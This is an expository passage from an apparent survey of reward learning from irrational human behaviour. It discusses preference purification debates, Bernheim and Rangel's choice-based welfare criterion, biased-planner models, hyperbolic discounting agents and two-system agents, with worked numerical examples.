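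Infante and colleagues object that purification treats people as rational agents trapped inside a psychological shell. In their main thought experiment, an ordinary man called Joe chooses cake or fruit at a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, but with unlimited attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choices reveal what Joe really prefers, so the display must not affect them. But suppose SuperReasoner's reasoning doesn't settle whether cake or fruit is better. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it. In that case, Joe's dependence on the display isn't an error that conceals a stable preference.

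They also question whether the doctor's model describes how patients reason. People in these surveys are told the probabilities, and someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1 percent chance would presumably say so if asked. They choose as if they held false beliefs, but this doesn't show that they tried to calculate the rational answer and made an error. Infante and colleagues do accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity, because price gives those options an objective ranking.

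Infante and colleagues argue that people are not made up of a reward function and a biased planner. A toy human is built that way, so a test on it has a right answer, and their objection doesn't affect the scoring. The objection instead casts doubt on whether a person like Joe has anything that corresponds to the toy human's reward function.

Hausman replied that one can infer what Joe prefers without imagining an inner agent. In his view, if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then his health and appearance matter more to him than the pleasure of sweets. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer that what Joe regrets can depend on where he is. In front of the mirror he regrets the cake, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking him which of the two is his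 true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is. They conclude that there is no general reason to expect people to have preferences that stay the same across contexts.

Their reply works because they describe Joe as also valuing small pleasures and spontaneity. If the smoker who regrets every cigarette never regrets abstaining, Hausman's inference looks much stronger for that person, and so does the case for a key that counts smoking as a mistake.

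*The econ within or the econ above*, a later defence of purification, separates procedural rationality (roughly, how someone reasons) from structural rationality (roughly, whether their attitudes fit together). It argues that an account based on structural rationality can keep the main idea of purification without an inner rational agent. This would answer the complaint about psychology. But a test also needs a specific set of true values, and coherence alone may not determine one, because someone who always values the mug at \$3.12 is as coherent as someone who always values it at \$7.12.

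Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. The doctor may need a consistent set of preferences to work with, and can tidy the patient's answers into such a set without claiming that the patient held it all along. An estimate of this kind can be more or less useful, but there is no true reward function to compare it with, so it can't be scored by distance or log loss. An experimenter could test a learner in the spirit of their view by writing an agent like Joe, whose choice depends on the display and who has no hidden ranking of cake and fruit. The learner would pass if it reported this dependence and fail if it confidently returned one ranking.

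### Keeping only the unambiguous choices

Bernheim and Rangel try to do without hidden preferences. In their framework, $x$ is unambiguously chosen over $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. The analyst decides which circumstances of a choice, such as its timing or framing, to treat as irrelevant to welfare. If these circumstances change the choice, the criterion doesn't rank the options. In a later essay, Bernheim argues that we should define welfare by choice because attempts to infer well-being from choices, or to measure it directly, run into serious conceptual difficulties.

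An agent might price the mug as the median students did, at \$7.12 if it owns one and \$3.12 if it doesn't. It would always take the mug over \$2 and \$8 over the mug. Between \$3.12 and \$7.12, its choice would depend on whether it owned the mug, so the criterion doesn't rank the mug against the money. A machine that gave this agent \$2 when it could have given it the mug would fail, but it could give the agent either the mug or \$5 without penalty. The criterion therefore gives the experimenter ordinal constraints but no way to calculate regret.

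Bernheim and Rangel prove that these constraints never form a circle, as long as the data include choices from every finite menu. They also prove that any other criterion that never overrules a choice settles fewer comparisons. However, a less consistent agent is easier to satisfy, and orthonormal's agent is an extreme case. Because it picks at random from the full menu, no outcome is unambiguously chosen over any other. Every machine therefore passes, including one that brings about D when it could have brought about A, which all three of the agent's orderings rank above D.

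Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst discard choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate the person. In their example, someone takes strawberry jam whenever only one other flavour is on offer, but takes nothing when there are thirty. One could argue that the large display was overwhelming. If the experimenter discards the four-outcome menu for a similar reason, the only comparison that survives is A over D. But the agent also picks at random from A, B and C and from B, C and D, so the same reason applies to those menus. Without them, the circle among A, B and C comes back, and the proof no longer applies because some menus are missing. The key can therefore be empty, sensible or circular, depending on which choices the experimenter counts.

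Green and Hojman (2007), whose work Bernheim and Rangel discuss, would judge welfare by unanimity among a person's conflicting preferences, much as orthonormal suggested. Bernheim and Rangel object that this doesn't generally agree with standard welfare analysis, even when someone chooses consistently. The two criteria do agree if the agent uses one ordering at a time instead of combining them by a vote, provided that it uses each ordering on every menu and the experimenter treats the change of ordering as irrelevant to welfare. This agent never picks D when A is available, so the experimenter can rank A above D without discarding any of its choices.

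## Writing a bias into the agent's planning equation

Once the true values are fixed, the experimenter has to write a planner that pursues them badly in some definite way. Chan and colleagues do this by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Psychologists have described far more irrationalities than anyone could simulate, some of them only in words, but the equation has just a few parts to alter. When the reward can depend on where an action leads, it reads

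$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\bigl[r+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

where $P(s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $r$ is the reward for that transition. Each row of the table changes one part of the equation and leaves the rest alone.

| Agent | Change to the equation | Behaviour at the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | $\max_a$ becomes an average of the options' values, weighted by $e^{\beta Q}$ | $\beta=0$: chooses at random; $\beta\to\infty$: rational |
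| Illusion of control | $P(s')$ becomes $P(s')^n$, rescaled to sum to 1 | $n\to 0$: thinks every possible next state equally likely; $n=1$: rational; $n\to\infty$: thinks the likeliest next state is certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | $P(s')$ becomes $P(s')\,e^{\omega(r+\gamma V(s'))}$, rescaled to sum to 1 | $\omega\to-\infty$: expects the worst; $\omega=0$: rational; $\omega\to\infty$: expects the best |
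| Prospect bias | $r$ becomes $\log(1+r)$ for a gain and $-c\log(1+\lvert r\rvert)$ for a loss | $c\to 0$: ignores losses; $c\to\infty$: cares mainly about avoiding them |
| Extremal | $r+\gamma V(s')$ becomes the larger of $r$ and $(1-\alpha)r+\alpha V(s')$ | $\alpha=0$: takes the best immediate reward; $\alpha\to 1$: seeks the highest single peak |
| Short-sighted discounting | $\gamma$ is lower than the true value | $\gamma=0$: sees only the immediate reward; true $\gamma$: rational |
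| Short horizon | the computer applies the equation only $h$ times | $h=1$: sees only the immediate reward; $h\to\infty$: rational |

They also simulate hyperbolic discounting, which gives the near future much more weight than the far future. No setting makes the prospect and extremal agents rational in general, so their biases can't be reduced to zero like those of the other agents.

Some of these agents may not behave as their names suggest. People often overestimate their control over random events, which corresponds to $n$ above 1. If an action works 80 percent of the time, an agent with $n=3$ believes it works 98 percent of the time. But an agent with $n=0.1$ believes it works only 53 percent of the time, so it underestimates its control, which is the opposite of an illusion of control.

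The extremal agent is based on duration neglect, people's tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment. At $\alpha=1$ it is meant to maximise the expected highest reward along the way. But Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, explain that replacing the sum with a maximum achieves this only when nothing is random. In their example, two policies both earn 6 at the first step. At the second step, one earns 12 or 0 and the other earns 9 or 7, with equal probability in each case. The expected peak is 9 for the first policy and 8 for the second. The altered equation averages the second step before comparing it with the 6, so it values the policies at 6 and 8, and the agent picks the wrong one. In a random environment, the extremal agent therefore only roughly maximises the expected peak. A learner that knows the equation can still learn from the agent's behaviour,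 but the agent represents duration neglect less accurately.

Because the Boltzmann agent's average appears inside $V$, the agent allows for its own later mistakes, and the repeated updates that solve the ordinary equation may not converge to a single answer. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) gives a two-state MDP in which the equation has two solutions for a range of $\beta$. In that range, the same reward function and $\beta$ can produce two different agents, depending on the starting guess, so an experimenter should check that different starting guesses lead to the same policy.

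### Optimism in a two-step problem

In an invented example with no discounting, a climber at a camp can stay there, for a reward of 0, or walk up to a pass, for a reward of −1.5 because of the effort. At the pass, the climber can turn back, for a reward of 0, or try for the summit. An attempt has an even chance of reaching the summit, for a reward of $\theta$, or ending in a fall, for a reward of −10. A learner knows all of this except whether $\theta$ is 2 or 4.

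The planner works backwards from the last choice. For a rational climber, trying for the summit is worth $0.5\times 4-0.5\times 10=-3$ if $\theta$ is 4, and −4 if $\theta$ is 2. The climber would turn back at the pass in both cases, and so would lose 1.5 by walking there. A rational climber therefore stays in camp for either value of $\theta$, and the learner finds out nothing about which value is correct.

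Now suppose the climber is optimistic, with $\omega=0.2$. If $\theta$ is 4, success gets a weight of $0.5e^{0.8}$, or 1.11, and falling gets $0.5e^{-2}$, or 0.07. After rescaling, the climber believes the chance of success is 94 percent, which makes the attempt seem worth 3.2. That is more than the 1.5 the climber loses by going to the pass, so the climber sets off. If $\theta$ is 2, the climber believes the chance is 92 percent and the attempt seems worth only 1.0, so the climber stays in camp. A learner given $\omega$ can therefore infer the summit's value from whether the climber leaves.

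The climber pays for revealing this. By the true probabilities, setting out for a summit worth 4 has a value of −4.5.

The strength of the bias also matters. At $\omega=0.1$ the climber stays in camp for both values of $\theta$, and at $\omega=1$ it sets off for both. Its behaviour depends on the reward only when $\omega$ is between these values.

### Biased agents in random environments

Chan and colleagues checked whether this also happens in environments not designed to produce it. They generated 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, in which each action could lead to either of two states, and set $\gamma$ to 0.99. Three states carried rewards with four possible values each, giving 64 candidate reward functions. They recorded agents for 3, 15 or 30 steps, starting 10 times from each state without a reward.

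The learner was given the MDP and the agent's exact planner, including the strength of its bias. It applied Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each reward function by the probability that an agent with those rewards would have acted as this one did. Its score was log loss, which starts at $\ln 64$, or about 4.16, for a learner that assigns equal probability to all 64 reward functions.

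With enough data, the learner recovered the reward better from a biased agent than from a rational one for at least one setting of every bias except prospect bias. The advantage grew as the record got longer. At 30 steps the most informative agent was an optimist with $\omega=3.16$, followed by an "illusion of control" agent with $n=0.1$, which underrates its control, and a Boltzmann agent with $\beta=10$.

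"At least one setting" is a fairly weak requirement. Many settings, especially the extreme ones, made inference worse, and Chan and colleagues used the results to choose each type's best setting before comparing it with the rational agent. All the improvements were statistically significant, but with about 800,000 simulated observations, even very small improvements would have been. The result is stronger evidence that a bias can help inference than that a typical amount of it does.

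It isn't clear why prospect bias is the exception. One plausible reason is that this agent still plans perfectly, only with recoded rewards, so its behaviour reveals roughly as little about its rewards as a rational agent's does. The logarithm also shrinks the differences between large rewards.

The pattern was similar in a 5-by-5 grid of slippery ice, where the agent looks for two rewards and loses 10 if it falls into a hole. If the larger reward is 4, a rational agent takes the same detour around the hole to reach it whether the smaller one is 1 or 0. An agent with a horizon of five steps goes to the smaller reward when it is 1 but not when it is 0, so an observer can infer the smaller reward's value from the agent's route. An optimist with $\omega=3.16$ takes the risky route past the hole towards whichever reward is larger, while the rational agent moves away from the hole in both cases.

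### Why a mistake can be informative

Mutual information measures how much an agent's policy reveals about its reward:

$$I(\theta;\pi)=H(\theta)-H(\theta\mid\pi)$$

$H(\theta)$ is the learner's uncertainty about the reward before it observes anything, and $H(\theta\mid\pi)$ is the average uncertainty left after it observes the policy. No learner can achieve an average log loss below $H(\theta\mid\pi)$. With two equally likely values for the summit, $H(\theta)$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The rational climber's policy has no mutual information with $\theta$, while the policy of the climber with $\omega=0.2$ has the full 0.69.

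A rational planner returns the same policy for all reward functions that share an optimal policy. A biased planner can return different policies for those reward functions, but it can also return the same policy for reward functions that a rational planner would distinguish. For example, if the summit were safe enough for a rational climber to attempt it at the higher value but not at the lower one, the climber with a large $\omega$ would act the same way at both values. Whether a bias helps therefore depends on the environment and on which rewards the learner is considering.

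Chan and colleagues prove that an irrational agent can fully reveal its reward function in an environment where a rational agent reveals nothing. They describe environments in which one action is best under every candidate reward function, so a rational agent behaves the same way whichever one it has. An irrational planner could still follow a different policy for each reward function. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 deterministic policies, enough to identify any of 1,024 reward functions. Chan and colleagues admit that such a planner is contrived.

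Their second proof uses the ordinary Boltzmann agent. Suppose one action has a reward of $\theta$, a positive whole number, and the other has a reward of 0. A rational agent always takes the first action, whatever $\theta$ is. A Boltzmann agent takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\theta})$, which is different for every $\theta$, so its policy identifies the reward exactly.

But a learner has to estimate the policy from the agent's choices. At $\beta=1$, the agent takes the worse action 27 percent of the time if $\theta$ is 1 and 12 percent of the time if $\theta$ is 2, and a learner can soon tell these apart. The agent errs only about once in 8,000 choices if $\theta$ is 9, and once in 22,000 if $\theta$ is 10. Although the proof guarantees that the policy contains the information, a learner might need an impractical amount of data to extract it.

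Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found the same effect when a learner could choose whom to ask. If A is slightly better than B, a perfectly rational teacher always picks A, so the learner finds out which is better but not by how much. A teacher who sometimes picks B shows that the gap is small. In a simulation with restaurants, the learner could consult 21 Boltzmann teachers with $\beta$ between 0 and 4, and was told each teacher's $\beta$. It did better by choosing the most informative teacher for each question than by always asking the most rational one. On average, it asked highly rational teachers at the start, to learn which features were good or bad, and noisier teachers later, to learn how much those features mattered.

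The learner's knowledge of the mistakes can be much looser than an exact formula. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that watches an optimal agent together with worse ones, and knows only an upper limit on how far each worse agent falls short of optimal. In a simple case, the optimal agent takes one action and a worse agent takes another. The optimal agent's choice implies that its action has at least as high a reward as the other. If the learner also knows that the worse agent falls short by at most 0.1, the two rewards must be within 0.1 of each other. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this rules out about four-fifths of the reward pairs that the optimal agent's choice left open. The worse agent's behaviour would not rule out any of them without such a limit.

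### What the short-sighted drivers revealed

Chan and colleagues' test in a more realistic setting used the simulated drivers from the discussion of scoring. The four candidate reward functions differed only in how much the driver cared about keeping to a target speed. The learner had a log loss of 0.690 with the three-step driver and 0.824 with the five-step driver, but did hardly better than guessing with the seven-step driver.

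The seven-step driver merged between the two other cars under all four reward functions. The drivers with shorter horizons did so only if their reward for speed was low enough, and otherwise left the road to overtake the car in front.

The log losses fit this description closely. If the behaviour divides the four reward functions into two pairs, the learner still has to guess within a pair, which gives a log loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. If it separates one reward function from the other three, the average log loss is $0.75\ln 3$, or 0.824. So the learner seems to have learned only whether the driver cared enough about speed to leave the road. This looks like a lot because there are only four candidates. With a continuous range of possible weights, the learner would know only which side of a threshold the driver's weight was on.

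The comparison with rational agents also calls for caution because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, a machine that only needs to act well in the same environment could imitate a rational agent without knowing its reward. The rational climber's behaviour doesn't reveal the value of the summit, but the machine doesn't need it, because staying in camp is best for both values. The value matters when conditions change. If someone fixed a rope that raised the chance of success to 80 percent, trying for the summit from the pass would be worth 1.2 if $\theta$ is 4 and −0.4 if it is 2. Chan and colleagues prove more generally that a machine facing a range of new transition probabilities needs the exact reward, which it can get from a Boltzmann agent but not from a rational one.

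### When the learner has the wrong bias

In these tests, the learner knew exactly how the agent planned. Chan and colleagues next had it assume that every agent was Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=10$. In the random MDPs, this wrong assumption harmed inference far more than any difference between correctly modelled biases did, and the learner could end up worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. The assumption also greatly harmed inference in the driving task.

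On average, a Bayesian learner can't do worse than its prior if its model is correct, but it can if the model is wrong. In an invented example, an agent chooses between a nearby reward of 1 and a distant reward that is either 1 or 4, with equal probability. The agent is too short-sighted to notice the distant reward, so it always takes the nearby one. A learner that assumes a far-sighted Boltzmann agent with $\beta=1$ expects this choice half the time if the distant reward is 1, and only 5 percent of the time if it is 4. After seeing one choice, the learner lowers its probability that the distant reward is 4 from 50 percent to 9 percent.

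If the distant reward is 1, this is an improvement, but if it is 4, the log loss is 2.45. The average over the two cases is 1.27, compared with 0.69 for the prior, and it rises to 2.36 after a second identical choice. A learner given the agent's horizon would stay at 0.69, because the choice would then contain no information about the distant reward. In the grid, an agent with a horizon of four steps or fewer misleads a Boltzmann learner in the same way, since it goes to the smaller reward because the larger one is beyond its horizon.

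A learner with a wrong model can still favour the right value. Suppose a Boltzmann learner with $\beta=1$ watches the optimistic climber set off and try for the summit. Under its model, this behaviour is very unlikely for both values of $\theta$, but less so if $\theta$ is 4, so it gives that value a probability of 71 percent. That is the correct value, though the learner could have learned more from what it saw.

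Chan and colleagues also tested learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases these did much better than the Boltzmann learner. A learner did better than the Boltzmann learner even when it confused the two forms of short-sightedness, assuming heavy discounting when the agent had a short horizon, or the reverse.

### Whether irrationality still helps when the bias is uncertain

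These results support modelling biases approximately rather than ignoring them. They don't show that an approximately modelled biased agent is a better source of information than a rational one, because the comparison was with a learner using the wrong model. Chan and colleagues say that benefiting from irrationality requires a precise model of it.

The climber example shows how much a learner can lose by not knowing $\omega$ precisely. Suppose the learner thinks $\omega$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1. If the climber stays in camp, $\theta$ must be 2. If the climber sets off, $\theta$ is 4 with probability two-thirds and 2 with probability one-third. On average the learner gains 0.22 of the 0.69 it would gain if it knew $\omega$. That is still more than it gets from the rational climber, but a learner certain of the wrong strength could do far worse. If $\omega$ is really 1 and $\theta$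 is 2, a learner convinced that $\omega$ is 0.2 would see the climber set off and wrongly conclude with certainty that the summit is worth 4.

The learner can still benefit under some uncertainty if it allows for that uncertainty, but the size of the benefit with real people is unknown. Most of Chan and colleagues' evidence comes from small artificial environments, and they offer an analysis rather than a practical algorithm. They argue that it is probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them rational. That may be true, but the learned model also has to be accurate, and learning it from behaviour is hard even in simulation. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) tried this and found that the gain over a wrong assumption was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a learned one.

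Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act irrationally, for example short-sightedly, when they demonstrate a task. The learner could then be given the bias, since someone had chosen it. They leave this to future studies with real people, and it would work only if those people kept to the prescribed bias.

### Later work with the same agents

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reused the short-sighted, extremal and optimistic agents to test a simpler remedy. Its learner keeps the Boltzmann model but estimates $\beta$ from a calibration stage, in which the agent pursues rewards given to the learner in advance. In grid environments, estimating $\beta$ led to lower regret than assuming $\beta=1$ with demonstrations from the short-sighted and extremal agents. It didn't help with the optimistic agent, and the learner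 often did much worse than one with the true model of the bias.

Optimism was the most informative bias in the random MDPs when the learner knew it exactly, but it may also be among the hardest to treat as noise. Ghosal and colleagues found that under very strong optimism or pessimism, no reward function they sampled made a Boltzmann agent behave much like the biased one. The two results come from different environments, so they are only loosely comparable. Under severe short-sightedness, a Boltzmann agent could match the behaviour closely, but about equally well with any of the rewards, so the learner could not identify the right reward from a good fit.

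Hong and colleagues build agents in the same way, giving them either a false transition model or a discount factor that is too low, to study how errors in the learner's model affect the inferred reward. They justify the false transition model with evidence that people underestimate the effects of inertia on a moving projectile.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, cite the finding that modelling irrationality improves inference, but they don't write an equation for each bias. They train language models on comparisons between answers, and a separate language model estimates the probability that the preferred answer reflects a bias. A higher estimate lowers $\beta$ for that comparison, which reduces its effect on the learned reward. In their main tests, three-quarters of the simulated preferences favoured the biased answer,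 and they report that the method made the trained model more likely to choose the unbiased one. The method discards whatever a bias might reveal about the reward, but it only needs a rough judgement that a bias is present.

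## Tests on agents that give in to temptation, hold false beliefs or are still learning

In their main tests, Chan and colleagues told the learner exactly which bias the agent had. Five years earlier, Evans and colleagues had set a harder task, in which the learner had to infer an agent's values, beliefs and bias together from a few of its walks to lunch.

The bias was hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form multiplies the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1/(1+d)$. A payment of \$100 today keeps its full value and \$110 tomorrow counts as 55, so the agent takes the \$100. But \$100 in 30 days counts as 3.23 and \$110 in 31 days counts as 3.44, so the agent prefers to wait the extra day. On day 30, its preference reverses and it takes the \$100.

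An agent with an ordinary discount factor never reverses its preference like this. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 per day, \$110 a day later is always worth 99 percent as much as \$100, whether the choice is today or a month away. Skalse and Abate (2025) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* that exponential discounting, which weights a reward at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$, is the only kind that never leads to such reversals.

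### Naive and sophisticated planners

An agent whose preferences will change also needs to predict its own later choices, and the discount formula doesn't provide that prediction. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym example. Joining the gym gives a reward of -1, exercising at the next step gives -16, and the step after that gives 30. The agent can instead go home at either of the first two steps, for a reward of 0.

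At the start, joining and exercising is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$, so it is better than going home. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so going home is better.

| Planner | How it treats its later choices | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Keeps to the plan it made at the start | Joins and exercises |
| Naive | Wrongly expects to keep to its plan | Joins, then goes home |
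| Sophisticated | Correctly expects to go home after joining | Goes home at once |

Evans and colleagues use the naive and sophisticated planners. Both choose by the Boltzmann rule, and both value an action $a$ in state $s$, at a delay of $d$ steps, by

$$EU_{s,d}[a]=\frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}\bigl[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\bigr]$$

where $U$ is the reward, $k$ sets the strength of the discounting, and $a'$ is the action the agent expects to take next. The naive planner predicts $a'$ as if it would still see the options from today's distance, using a delay of $d+1$. The sophisticated planner predicts $a'$ with a delay of 0, which is how it will actually choose when the time comes.

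The agents walk around a grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be tempting from close by and still be worth less overall. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe by the shortest route. This takes her past a donut store, and she goes in. A rational agent would not take this route, because if it wanted a donut it would go to the nearer branch. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she avoids the donuts by taking a longer route to the cafe.

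### Inferring values, beliefs and bias together

The learner starts with a large set of possible agents. Each one combines a reward for every restaurant, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a level of noise, a value of $k$ and a type (naive, sophisticated or non-discounting). Evans and colleagues gave each quantity a uniform prior over a limited range and divided the ranges into a grid of values. The learner then calculates how likely each agent is to take the observed walk and applies Bayes' rule.

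The two main explanations for Alice's walk are that she is very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut store, or she wouldn't have set off for it. But she can't value it much more, or she would have walked past the donuts. Beth's detour also limits the possibilities. If she valued the cafe very highly and discounted only a little, she could have safely taken the short route.

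A false belief could also explain Beth's route. Suppose the noodle shop is closed and the learner doesn't know whether Beth knew that. She may have been walking there, found it closed and settled for the cafe. The more strongly she believed the shop was open, the more her route suggests that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, her route contains no information about how much she likes them.

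Evans and colleagues then showed the learner three walks by one agent, which went twice to the donut store and once to the cafe, taking Beth's detour. The learner inferred a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the cafe. A learner that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as noise. The 0.59 depends partly on the prior, since it rose when Evans and colleagues gave high noise a lower prior probability.

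Evans and colleagues also described a case of procrastination in a talk on this work. A friend wants comments on a paper that is due in eight days. The agent can promise to help and then do the work on any later day. It loses 1 unit of utility by doing the work and a tiny amount for each day of delay after the promise. Once the work is done, it gains $R$ units a day until the deadline. If the agent works on the day after promising, it gains $R$ six times. A rational agent therefore helps if $R$ is more than about 1/6, and otherwise does not promise.

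Suppose that $R$ is 0.6 and that the agent is naive, with $k=1$ and no noise (these numbers are invented). On the first day, promising now and working tomorrow seems worth

$$-\tfrac12+0.6\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\tfrac15+\tfrac16+\tfrac17+\tfrac18\right)\approx 0.23$$

so the agent promises. The next day, working at once seems worth −0.04 and working tomorrow seems worth 0.16, so the agent waits. It makes the same choice the day after, and by then too few days remain for the work to seem worthwhile. It never helps, although helping promptly would have gained it 2.6 in total without discounting.

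Evans and colleagues showed their learners an agent that promised and then did nothing for the remaining seven days. The learner that assumed optimal planning inferred a low $R$. It also had to infer a lot of noise, because an optimal agent doesn't give up utility to make a promise it won't keep. The learner that allowed for discounting also inferred a fairly low $R$, but a higher one, because discounting could explain part of the delay.

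### Human judges in place of an answer key

Evans and colleagues scored the restaurant inferences against people's judgments of the same walks, rather than against values the researchers had written down. They did this because they assumed that people are good at reading each other's preferences in everyday situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the agent had accurate information, and they had already seen two episodes that suggested she preferred the cafe. They rated several explanations for the walk from 1 to 3, and gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it.

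In the second experiment, the agent might have been misinformed, and 71 people saw one of the walks without any earlier episodes. They wrote their own explanations, which mentioned temptation less often than a false belief or a plain preference, such as liking the second donut store better than the first. The learner also ranked temptation below these explanations, because temptation produces the observed walks only for a narrow range of rewards. The judges and the learner agreed on the three most likely explanations for each walk, which is fairly good evidence that the learner considers the sorts of explanation that people do.

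The third experiment, which used the three walks with two visits to the donut store, gives much weaker evidence. Of 50 judges, 54 percent thought the agent preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues report a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 7 points, which includes 50 percent, so the judges may have been evenly split. The interval also looks too narrow, because 7 points is about one standard error for 50 independent answers, and a 95 percent interval would be about twice as wide.

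It's also hard to compare the 54 percent, which is a share of the judges, with the learner's 0.59, which is a degree of confidence. If every judge had been 59 percent confident in the cafe and had named the restaurant they thought more likely, all 50 would have named the cafe. The result suggests that not everyone assumes an agent likes best whatever it chooses most often, but 50 people guessing at random could easily have produced it too.

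Even complete agreement wouldn't show that the learner had found the agent's values, because the judges could make the same mistakes as the learner. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for further work.

### Two agents that behave alike at the gym

Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent's discounting isn't exponential, IRL generally can't learn enough about the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy, whichever algorithm is used. A learner can therefore be unable to tell what would be good for the agent even if it knows exactly how the agent discounts.

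Suppose two agents in the gym example are sophisticated and Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$. The first has Skalse and Abate's rewards, and the second has invented ones.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | −0.33 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Probability of joining | 39% | 39% |
| Probability of exercising after joining | 27% | 27% |
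| Value of joining and exercising, seen from the start | 1 | −0.83 |

Nobody could tell these agents apart by watching them at the gym, however many visits they made. But if their values are the ones they start with, a machine that made both agents join and exercise would help the first and harm the second.

This couldn't happen in the same gym if the agents discounted exponentially, because they would weigh the effort of exercising against its benefit in the same proportion at both steps. The two probabilities would then determine the value of the whole plan. A hyperbolic agent changes how it weighs effort against benefit as exercise gets closer, so its choices at the gym don't fully reveal how it weighed the two at the start.

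The two agents would choose differently if each could decide at the start whether to book a session that it couldn't cancel, with the same total costs and benefits. The first would book 73 percent of the time and the second 30 percent. An experimenter who wants to know whether a learner can recover a tempted agent's values should therefore consider giving the agent some chances to commit in advance.

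The ambiguity is likely to be worse for Evans and colleagues' learner, which also has to infer the discounting, the noise and the beliefs. When several combinations explain the walks about equally well, which one the learner favors depends on its prior.

### An agent with two systems

Peysakhovich did have an answer key, the rewards of his agent's deliberate system 2. As before, system 2 rates the donut at −1 and the kale smoothie at 1, while the quick system 1 rates them at 1 and 0. System 2 makes the decision, but it pays a control cost for every unit of reward that it denies system 1. If $\psi$ is the cost per unit, the agent values an action at

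$$r_2(a)-\psi\,\bigl[\max_{a'} r_1(a')-r_1(a)\bigr]$$

The donut is worth −1, and kale is worth $1-\psi$, so the agent eats the donut if $\psi$ is more than 2.

Suppose the agent chooses today but eats the snack tomorrow, and the discount factors are 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2. After discounting, kale is worth 1.98 more than the donut to system 2, and the control cost is $0.6\psi$, so the agent chooses kale as long as $\psi$ is below 3.3. If $\psi$ is between 2 and 3.3, the agent eats a donut today but commits to kale for tomorrow, the same sort of reversal that a hyperbolic discounter shows.

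When the agent has to walk to its food, the control cost also depends on what system 1 expects to happen later. Peysakhovich borrows the word "naive" for a system 1 that expects the agent to follow system 1's preferences from the next step onwards, and "sophisticated" for one that correctly predicts what the agent will do.

In his example, an agent can stop now or go on to a second point, where it can stop or take a donut. Suppose it would stop at the second point anyway. Stopping now has no control cost if system 1 is sophisticated, because system 1 wasn't expecting a donut. A naive system 1 still expects the donut, so stopping now does have a control cost.

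Peysakhovich put both versions in a grid with one donut and one kale smoothie, where eating either ends the episode. Starting from the corner, both reach the kale by a path that avoids the donut. The agent with a sophisticated system 1 passes one step away from the donut, while the agent with a naive system 1 stays much further away.

The control cost in the grid was 5, outside the range from 2 to 3.3, but the agent could still reverse its choice because the range depends on the delay. If both snacks are two steps away, the upper limit is $2\times(0.99/0.6)^2$, or about 5.4. An agent with $\psi=5$ would therefore choose the donut if both snacks were one step away but the kale if both were two steps away. The distances in the grid differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it fits Peysakhovich's report that agents starting close to the donut eat it.

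For the learning test, he sampled 50 slightly noisy paths, starting anywhere on the grid except on the snacks, and gave each learner the true discount factors. Standard IRL inferred that both versions of the agent liked donuts, because a rational agent would eat a nearby donut only if its reward were positive. Given the choice, a machine would therefore give the agent a donut rather than nothing, leaving the agent worse off by 1 according to system 2's rewards.

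With the correct version of the two-system model, the learner inferred that only system 1 liked donuts. But it couldn't have recovered every part of the agent, because system 1's rewards affect choices only after they are multiplied by $\psi$. A mild craving with a high control cost therefore produces the same behaviour as a strong craving with a low one. This ambiguity doesn't matter for a machine that serves system 2, provided the learner gets system 2's rewards right.

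Peysakhovich also tested each learner on the version of the agent that the other learner assumed. The learner that assumed a sophisticated system 1 still ranked the naive agent's preferences correctly. The learner that assumed a naive system 1 made the same sort of mistake about the sophisticated agent as standard IRL did.

If nobody knows which version is right, this result favours assuming a sophisticated system 1. But it comes from one grid with one set of rewards, and Peysakhovich doesn't explain why only one of the two wrong assumptions leads to failure. He thinks the naive version is more psychologically plausible and leaves the question to experiments.

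The inference was also hard to compute. Methods that improved an estimate in small steps got stuck on very poor answers, so Peysakhovich used a slower method that searches more widely. In a larger world, a learner with the right model might still fail because its search doesn't find a good estimate.

### Wrong beliefs and a failing memory

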